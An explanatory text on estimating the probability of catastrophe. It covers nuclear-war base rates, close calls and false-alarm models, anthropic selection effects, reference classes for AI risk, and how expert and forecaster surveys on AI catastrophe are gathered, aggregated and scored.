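How much the record should change a forecaster's estimate depends on how sure they were at the start. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines a forecaster in 1962 who expects a crisis as bad as the one over Cuba in 4% of years and gives each a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war, which makes the chance of nuclear war 1% a year. After 62 years without nuclear war, a forecaster who had been very unsure of the 1% should lower it to about 0.64%, while one who had been almost certain of it should lower it only to 0.99%. Dynomight thinks the politics behind nuclear war is too complicated for anyone to be that certain, which seems right.

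### From one year to the rest of the century

Martin Hellman, an engineer who has long studied nuclear risk, states it as a chance per year. If that chance is p, the chance of at least one war in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

There are 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100.

| Chance per year | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 74 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 7% |
| 0.6% | 6% | 36% |
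| 1% | 10% | 52% |
| 1.2% | 11% | 59% |

Adding 1% for each year would give 74%, which is too high because it counts futures with two wars twice. If the risk varies from year to year but is always fairly small, using the average gives nearly the same answer.

Laplace's rule implies a lower figure than the 59% in the last row, because each further year of peace would reduce the estimate for the years after it. With this adjustment, the rule gives 74/156, or 47%.

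None of these figures is the probability of a global catastrophe, and the rule of succession doesn't distinguish a small nuclear war from one on that scale. No nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity in the last 81 years, so the rule gives 1.2% for that as well. Both estimates could be right only if every nuclear war were that deadly. If one in ten were, a 1% annual risk of nuclear war would mean a 0.1% annual risk of global catastrophe, or 7% by 2100. This is close to the 8% that the median nuclear expert gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but it depends on the one-in-ten share, which is invented for illustration.

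Participants in that tournament disagreed about which historical events to count. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than a tenth of humanity. Others counted all hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years. Some excluded the Second World War as an exception and also got zero. One team noted that these choices could change an estimate tenfold or more.

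There is a good case for leaving 1945 out of the base rate. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that the United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons and had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation. It had also invented the weapons during the war, which can't happen again. But they raise another problem with the base rate that leaving out the only nuclear war doesn't solve. The danger changes with politics, so a long-run average may be badly wrong for a year in which nuclear powers are close to fighting.

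### False alarms and other close calls

Researchers also study events that might have led to a nuclear war. In November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a large Soviet attack because a technician had loaded a training tape into a computer used for real warnings. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

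In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistakenly reported five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He had no proof, but he doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles.

Lists of such events vary widely in length. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, including wars and crises as well as false alarms. According to Common Dreams, the Lancet Commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. An accident, such as the crash of a bomber carrying nuclear weapons, is dangerous in itself but leads to war only if someone mistakes it for an attack. Close calls have no agreed definition, so the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 would probably appear on some lists and not others. The United States is also more open about its mistakes than other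 nuclear powers, so its incidents are easier to find.

To get a probability from such a list, someone has to judge how likely each incident was to end in war. Spencer Graves, who uses this method, has faced the objection that this is pure speculation. He replies that people who refuse to speculate end up behaving as if the risk were negligible, which is also a guess. That is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is reliable.

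The absence of nuclear war since 1945 provides a rough check on these judgements. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes Julia Galef, a podcast host, who would have given many of the close calls a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. She began to doubt these estimates when she noticed that together they made the absence of war very surprising. If each of the Lancet Commission's 21 close calls had an independent 25% chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one every time would be about 0.2%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 81%.

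Another approach estimates the risk of nuclear war from the ratio of near misses to accidents in industry. According to the forum post *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, industries record between 100 and 3,000 near misses for each accident. Applied to 21 close calls, these ratios imply a 0.7% to 19% chance of at least one war. However, the industries define near misses differently, and none of their definitions was written for nuclear warnings.

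### Multiplying alarms by the chance of a launch

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents the most detailed public model of a nuclear war started by a false alarm. The model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that a false alarm passes every check and leads to a launch by the United States or Russia.

In the American system, officers hold a first conference when one type of sensor gives a signal. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 of these a year. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm an attack, officers hold a more serious conference, which happened either twice a year or not at all. The last stage brings in the president and has no known American case. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian procedures are similar. They place the 1983 alarm at the second stage and know of only one alarm that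 reached the last, in 1995, when Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian scientific rocket might be a missile from a submarine and Russia's leaders considered whether to retaliate.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance that a leader who receives such a warning would launch. No leader has ever done this, so Barrett and colleagues use the same starting assumption as Laplace. After one alarm and no launch, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-three chance of a launch at the next alarm. Few people would defend that figure, and Barrett and colleagues say their model's weakness may be most obvious here.

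Their mean estimate is a 2% chance of such a war each year, and their median is 0.9%. The 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%. If the risk stayed constant for 74 years, the low end would mean a 1.5% chance of war over that period and the high end more than 99%. If leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% a year.

Halving the number of false alarms in the model doesn't halve the estimated risk, which matters for anyone who hopes that AI will improve warning systems. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that officers can be relied on to stop them, so the model assigns each alarm a higher chance of reaching a leader.

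Baum and colleagues describe an earlier model by Hellman, for a full-scale war that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, of which one did. He then gave a 10 to 50% chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for escalation from there to full-scale war:

0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.02% per year

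0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5% per year

The first two numbers come from history, but from only three events. The last two, which account for the whole 25-fold range, are judgement.

Carl Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds? Assessing the Probability of a Nuclear War*, combined the risks from crises, accidents and conventional wars, and concluded that nuclear war had been more than 50% likely over the previous 66 years, an average of just over 1% a year. Barrett and colleagues also observe that their median is close to another of Hellman's estimates, about 1% a year from all causes. They took their crisis rate from Hellman, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

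### Fragile peace or working safeguards

Historians and analysts disagree about how close the same incidents came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Patricia Lewis and others argue that many came quite close, and a 2017 study in which Bruno Tertrais argues that none has since 1945.

Accounts of nuclear close calls often disagree about what happened. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the commander ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow its launch. In another, Arkhipov helped calm the commander down, but the submarine never came close to firing.

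Even when the facts are clear, a close call is evidence of two things at once. It shows that dangerous errors happen, and that something stopped this one. Suppose there are k close calls in n years and none leads to war. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one will at 1/(k + 2), so the annual risk is:

(k / n) × 1 / (k + 2)

For 21 close calls in 63 years, the estimate is 1.4%. If historians found 21 more, it would rise only to 1.5%, because close calls would look twice as common but the safeguards would also look almost twice as reliable. A longer list of close calls is therefore not much reason for alarm by itself.

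The more important questions are how each error was stopped and whether the same thing would work again. In 1979, a routine comparison with other sensors exposed the false alarm, as the system was designed to do. In 1983, much depended on one officer's judgement, and another might have passed the warning on. Even then, his superiors and the country's leaders would have had to believe it before a war could start. Nobody knows how likely they were to believe it during one of the tensest years of the Cold War, so we cannot say whether the incident was a narrow escape.

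### What survivors can learn from having survived

Another objection to using the historical record is that it could never include a nuclear war that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. People who look back will always find a past without extinction, however dangerous that past was. Researchers call this an observation selection effect.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put the argument into a formula, which Ćirković had already published in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories that still have people in them at the end, the share that include the catastrophe is:

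PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the survivors would find the catastrophe in their past only 9% of the time, so they would underestimate its true probability, P, by a factor of 5.5. As Q falls towards zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate for events certain to kill everyone.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) avoided the problem by using the ages of planets instead of Earth's survival. They found that external catastrophes destroy a given planet less than once in a billion years. This is reassuring about physical and astronomical risks, but it doesn't apply to risks from weapons or AI.

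The main critic, the philosopher Teruji Thomas, accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Survivors should expect to find fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies, but their survival is also evidence that the true rate is low. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out.

Suppose, for example, that a planet has passed through 11 long periods, and its inhabitants find traces of one giant eruption. Any such eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The inhabitants consider two possibilities, that eruptions happen in half of all periods or in one of every 11.

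- Survival for 11 periods is about 281 times as likely if eruptions are rare.
- Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely if eruptions are common.
- Together, the evidence favours rare eruptions by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1.

The ratio would also be 72 to 1 if eruptions were harmless and the inhabitants had counted them, so their record is as good a guide as any other record of the same length.

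Thomas compares this with research on diet. If a researcher seeks out 100-year-olds who eat Mediterranean food, their long lives are little evidence about the food, because the researcher would have found such people anyway. If the researcher picks people who eat this food when they are young and they all reach 100, their long lives are much stronger evidence. Thomas thinks our position is more like the second case. He imagines a Martian who watches Earth and would exist whatever happened here. She knows everything we know about Earth's past, so we should reach the same estimate as she does. Our estimates should differ only if being human rather than Martian is further evidence about eruptions, and it's hard to see why it would be.

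For nuclear war, the dispute makes little practical difference, because humanity would probably survive even a very large one and the survivors could learn that it had happened. If the chance of survival, Q, is 99%, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues reduces a true probability of 50% only to 49.7%. Selection therefore can't explain why Galef's 25% estimates fit history so badly. Selection could matter more for AI if a loss of control would leave no survivors. But there is almost no record of advanced AI to correct, so finding relevant history is the more serious problem.

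### Which past cases resemble advanced AI

A base rate needs a reference class, meaning a group of past cases similar enough to the new one to be a guide. Nuclear war has an obvious class to start with, but AI has several, and they lead to very different estimates. The table applies Laplace's rule to six possible classes. The totals of 100 technologies and 50 warnings are invented. The resulting probabilities don't apply to a set period, because each case is a whole technology, species or warning.

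| Reference class | Cases | Disasters | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important technologies | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Warnings that the world would end | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| Technologies that could kill a tenth of humanity (nuclear weapons and engineered diseases) | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Other human species, after modern humans spread | 4 | 4 | 83% |
| The same four species and the seven other living great apes | 11 | 4 | 38% |
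| No past case is similar enough | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Estimating AI's risk from humanity's survival of earlier technologies gives a result that depends on which technologies are counted. Most, such as the bicycle, could never have caused a global catastrophe. Doubling the list with harmless inventions would roughly halve the estimated risk without telling anyone more about AI. If the list includes only technologies that could kill hundreds of millions of people, there are too few to support a confident forecast in either direction.

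The comparison with other species treats AI systems as more capable rivals. Neanderthals and at least three other human species died out after modern humans spread, though scientists still disagree about how much modern humans caused this. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have survived, but all seven species are endangered, and their future depends largely on what humans decide. Their situation resembles a loss of control more than extinction. An important difference is that people design, train and test AI systems, whereas Neanderthals had no such influence over modern humans. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about whether this helps enough, and counting extinct species can't settle the question.

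Failed predictions of doom are a good reason to be suspicious of the next one, particularly if it rests on the same kind of reasoning. But a prophet's mistake about the date of the Last Judgement is poor evidence about a computer scientist's argument. If a forecaster puts both in the same reference class, the resulting estimate depends mostly on how many prophets the forecaster counts.

If a forecaster rejects every historical comparison, Laplace's rule has no cases to count and gives a probability of 50%. It would give the same 50% to an AI-caused golden age or any other unprecedented event, so the figure isn't a neutral estimate. A forecaster who finds no past case similar enough has to rely on a step-by-step argument such as Carlsmith's.

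A forecaster can also divide their confidence among several classes. Someone who is 90% sure that AI belongs with ordinary technologies, and gives 10% to the comparison with all 11 species, gets:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 38% ≈ 4.7%

About four-fifths of that total comes from the species comparison, which the forecaster considers unlikely to be right. Doubling the list of harmless technologies would lower the result by less than half a percentage point, while doubling the weight on the species comparison would raise it to more than 8%. Two people who agree on every historical fact can therefore reach very different estimates if they disagree about how much an AI system resembles a rival species.

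## How probabilities are collected from experts, forecasters and the public

Forecasts based on history or step-by-step arguments still rely on judgement for their most important numbers, so researchers ask many people for their estimates and publish a summary. The results depend heavily on whom the researchers invite, how they word the question, whether participants can argue with one another, and what they pay participants for.

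### A single questionnaire

The simplest method is to send a questionnaire to everyone in a field. In autumn 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those it reached took part, or 2,778 people. They were paid for taking part, regardless of how accurate their forecasts turned out to be.

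Each respondent saw only some of the questions. The question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, which Kauk later gave to language models, received 1,321 answers. The mean answer was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned other respondents a different wording, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. This is a narrower event, because people who fully control an AI could also use it to cause extinction. It can't be more likely than the broader event, but the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader wording. The mention of lost control may have made a disaster easier to imagine, like the invasion of Poland in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

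Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. If experts can be this inconsistent about their own subject, readers shouldn't treat their 5% as a precise measurement.

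We also don't know what the 85% who didn't respond would have said. Researchers who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer such a survey, or those who find the subject silly may skip it. Either would raise the result.

### A tournament with money for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave its 169 participants much more time and a reason to debate their forecasts. It ran from June to October in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in teams that mixed the two groups. In the final stage, each team saw another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

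Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. It is testing whether skill at predicting other people's answers is an early sign of skill at long-range forecasting. The participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. They weren't necessarily right about the risk, since people with common opinions may find other people's opinions easier to guess.

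The table gives the median forecasts. In the rows about AI, the domain experts are specialists in AI.

| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from AI by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Global catastrophe from AI by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Global catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
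| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |

The experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 about six times the probability that the superforecasters did. The two groups disagreed much less about nuclear catastrophe, a subject with a longer history, which the experts put at 8% and the superforecasters at 4%.

Four months of debate changed few minds. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. He described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. He suspected that the experts who joined such an unusual project were especially open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone. His guess is reasonable, but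 nobody tested the participants' personalities.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Some may have linked these risks, for example because they expected AI to help people design diseases. But the pattern suggests that part of the disagreement was about how dangerous the world is in general, which would help explain why arguments about AI changed their estimates so little.

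### Nuclear specialists on the years to 2045

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues report the largest survey of specialists on nuclear war. They gave 110 experts and 41 superforecasters two questionnaires a month apart. The median participant spent nine hours on them and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert gave 5%, the median superforecaster 1%, and the median member of a sample of the American public 10%. The experts' median is about 0.25% a year. Laplace's rule gave about 1.2% a year for a nuclear war of any size, so the two estimates would be consistent if roughly one nuclear war in five killed at least ten million people.

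Participants also said how particular events would change their forecasts. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it, and gave an invasion by 2030 a 25% chance. The median forecast did not change if missile submarines became easier to detect, which is surprising because many analysts worry that AI will make them easier to detect. Participants may have doubted that governments would respond with a first strike, or thought the effect too small to change a rounded number.

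Earlier surveys of nuclear specialists asked about events of very different sizes, so their annual figures can't show whether specialists have become more or less worried. In 2005, 79 specialists gave a median probability of 20% to a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year, and a single bomb would have counted as an attack. In the 2022 tournament, nuclear experts gave an 8% probability to a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which works out to about 0.11% a year.

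Polls that offer words instead of numbers are even harder to compare, because people differ widely in what they mean by "likely". Williams and colleagues cite a February 2024 poll in which 67% of American adults called a nuclear war within ten years "very likely" or "fairly likely". The 67% is the share of people who chose those words, not an estimate of the chance of war.

### A panel that answers every month

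In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which sends its members new questions about once a month. Separate surveys can give different results just because different people answered them. With a fixed panel, researchers can see whether individuals have changed their minds. Sarma and colleagues consider this a partial remedy for the weaknesses of expert surveys.

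Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They wanted the people a government would be most likely to consult, so they invited widely cited AI researchers, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. The first three surveys included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists had joined.

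The experts who responded differed from those who were invited. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the invited experts but 28% of the respondents, while employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the invited experts but 8% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by weighting, or counting some people's answers more than others'. Reducing a group's share from 28% to 14%, for example, means counting each member's answer about half as much.

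Suppose, with invented figures, that the effective altruists give an average of 20% to some disaster and everyone else gives 5%. The overall average before and after weighting is:

0.28 × 20% + 0.72 × 5% = 9.2%

0.14 × 20% + 0.86 × 5% = 7.1%

Weighting the real data made no meaningful difference to the early results, which were mostly about the pace and use of AI. This suggests that an uneven mix of the traits the researchers recorded did not skew those results much. But weighting by profession or age would not reveal whether worried economists were more likely to join than relaxed ones.

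The panel pays for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, so members do best by giving their real beliefs. This works for questions that resolve soon, but it can't reward a good answer about 2100. Members also put limited thought into their answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, which covered several subjects, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

### What the panel expects from slow and rapid progress

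The panel answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The table combines the results that the Forecasting Research Institute published that summer with the overall estimates quoted in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

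| Median expert | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from AI by 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Global catastrophe from AI by 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Global catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | Not reported | 10% | 15% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | About 30% | Not reported | 67% |

The institute calculated the last row by dividing each expert's AI estimate by the same expert's estimate for all causes, then taking the median. If one person had given all the median answers, those answers would imply a risk of about 5% from causes other than AI in both scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI accounts for 10% out of a total of 15%. In the slow scenario, AI accounts for 2%, which is about 30% of a total near 7%. Almost all the extra risk in the rapid scenario would then come from AI.

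The institute summarises the difference between the scenarios as a fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The experts who explained their answers mostly said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed, as Carlsmith and Soares did, about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

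Conditional forecasts show what people expect to occur together but not what causes what, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes as a known flaw. For example, a bitter race between the United States and China could both speed up AI and make war more likely, and a law that slowed AI would not necessarily end the rivalry. A fivefold difference therefore doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths.

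It's also unclear how likely the experts think each scenario is. In 2025 the institute asked them what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best description of progress. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The institute first reported these as the chances of the scenarios, then changed its wording after readers objected. A forecaster who answers 23% for rapid progress could still be certain that it won't be the most popular choice, for example because they are sure that 60% of the panel will choose moderate progress.

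If we use those shares as probabilities anyway, the overall 5% by 2100 implies a risk of about 4.4% under moderate progress:

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 4.4% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 5%

That estimate falls between the other two, as it should. This comparison tests whether the answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that a much smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, would happen by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has a 50% chance of coming by 2035, so the experts' numbers imply about a 31% chance by then. The experts most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

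The superforecasters' figure is high, even though superforecasters in 2022 gave much lower estimates of AI catastrophe than experts did. They seem to think AI can do harm but may doubt that a serious accident would grow into one that kills hundreds of millions of people. However, the 2026 panel is a different sample from the 2022 one.

The next survey, in June and July 2026, was about benefits and produced no new estimates of catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. This is compatible with a 10% chance of catastrophe in the rapid scenario, because a chance that small barely changes the median of the possible outcomes.

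In September the institute also began to collect forecasts from four leading AI models. Their median probability of a global catastrophe from AI was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the experts' figures. The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Models can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired and can update their forecasts as news arrives. But they may share errors, like the 241 models in Kauk's poll, so four models are unlikely to be as informative as four independent experts.

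### Anonymous rounds of revision

The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another without a famous colleague dominating the discussion. They answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 specialists from 37 countries. It is the source of the headline that 18 of 24 AI risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

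The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three. The researchers or other experts had picked out 826 people, of whom 163 took part. The other 109 participants filled in a public form or responded to messages sent through professional networks. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

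Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk over the next five years. Putting 20 points on the highest level meant a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest average chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. Both fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, affordable precautions.

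The researchers give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. The interval shows how much the average estimate might have varied with a different sample of similar experts. It is not a range for the true risk, which could lie outside it if the experts share a mistake.

These figures are far higher than the tournament's 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, largely because the event being forecast is much smaller and financial losses alone can meet its definition. The researchers first planned a financial threshold of $10 billion but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year.

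They also warn that specialists may overestimate the dangers they study, and that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Adding up the 24 probabilities would not give an overall risk, because the same event could be counted twice. An AI-designed disease, for instance, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

### Why the numbers differ

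The table compares the main results. Except for the Delphi study, which reports a mean, the figures are medians.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |
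| Williams and colleagues | Nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million | 2045 | 5% |
| 2026 expert panel | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk specialists | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |

The three 5% figures are for different events, so their agreement means very little. Comparing cases where only one thing changes helps show how much each choice matters.

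Estimates depend heavily on the severity threshold and the deadline. The experts on the 2026 panel gave a 62% probability to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and 2% to a global catastrophe from AI by the same date. Their estimate for a global catastrophe is about 17 times as high for 2100 as for 2030.

The answer format can greatly affect estimates, at least among people who are not used to small probabilities. In a survey of the public alongside the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", after seeing examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples may have had more effect than the odds format, because they prompted people to consider tiny numbers.

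An employee of the institute wrote in the discussion that the effect was probably much smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had opinions about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but as a commenter replied, an effect a thousand times smaller would still be enormous. Until someone repeats the experiment with experts, we can't rule out that percentages inflate their estimates too.

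The estimate depends on who answers. At a public talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%.

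The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The question had also changed. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which removes one of the main reasons for hope, and they chose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number.

Another question shows the effect of the audience more clearly, because its wording stayed the same. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Among American voters, 70% had agreed with the same statement, as had about 40% of Harvard undergraduates, although those polls were one to three years older.

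After the talk, the median estimate of the risk rose to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares use the midpoint of each range and report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same range, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The median jumped by 20 points because a few people moved past 60% and no range had a midpoint between 50% and 70%. Newcomers to the subject moved the most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

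Differences in recruitment also make it hard to see trends. AI experts gave a median of 12% for a global catastrophe by 2100 in the 2022 tournament and 5% on the 2026 panel. The drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the institute recruited the two groups differently. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, while the panel's designers deliberately gave such people's answers less weight.

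### Combining many answers into one

Researchers can publish very different headline figures from the same set of answers, depending on whether they report the median or the mean. Suppose five forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%. The mean is 12.6%, and most of it comes from the forecaster who answered 50%.

A third method, the geometric mean of odds, is popular among forecasters. The odds of an event with probability p are:

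p / (1 − p)

A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and 10% gives odds of about 0.11. To combine five forecasts, multiply their odds together and take the fifth root. If the result is o, the combined probability is:

o / (1 + o)

For the five forecasters, o is about 0.030, which gives 2.9%. The table shows what happens if one of them changes their mind.

| Five forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
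|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 50% | 2% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| The highest rises to 90% | 2% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| The lowest falls to 0.0001% | 2% | 12.6% | 0.7% |

Neither change affects the median. The mean is very sensitive to high answers, but it barely changes if someone answers one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers in both directions, so one very low answer can lower it a lot. It becomes zero if anyone answers 0%, as some respondents to the 2023 survey did.

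The best method depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of the five has understood the problem and we have no idea which, the mean is the right probability to bet on. If some of them misread the question or typed a careless number, the median is safer. The geometric mean of odds is better when the forecasters are all competent and each has seen part of the evidence, because it gives weight to the information in a very low estimate.

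Another drawback of medians is that they may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide their confidence among slow, moderate and rapid progress, and each gives 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the others. The median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. Murphy and colleagues therefore reported means for their question about the three scenarios, although they used medians for most other questions.

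When forecasters disagree widely, combining their probabilities into one number does not create a consensus. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters, the worried group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The mean is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Neither is close to what either group believes, so publishing the two groups' estimates separately is more informative.

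Some critics think governments shouldn't use any of these numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that they come from no validated method and make vague fears look more precise than they are. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, objects to forecasts of existential risk from AI but not to forecasting in general. He advises the expert panel and values its work on other questions.

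Pooling 300 guesses reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it can't supply evidence that none of the 300 people has. This is a strong reason not to treat a median of 5% as a measured accident rate. It is a weaker reason not to ask for numbers at all, because verbal estimates can hide disagreement. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 American military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly took this to mean that it would probably work.

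## How forecasts are scored, and why catastrophe is hard to score

Nobody can score a phrase like "a fair chance", but anyone can score a number once they know what happened. The most common measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If a forecaster states a probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is:

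(p − o)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The military chiefs who gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success would get 0.3², or 0.09, because the invasion failed. Some researchers double the score, so figures from different studies can be compared directly only if they use the same scale.

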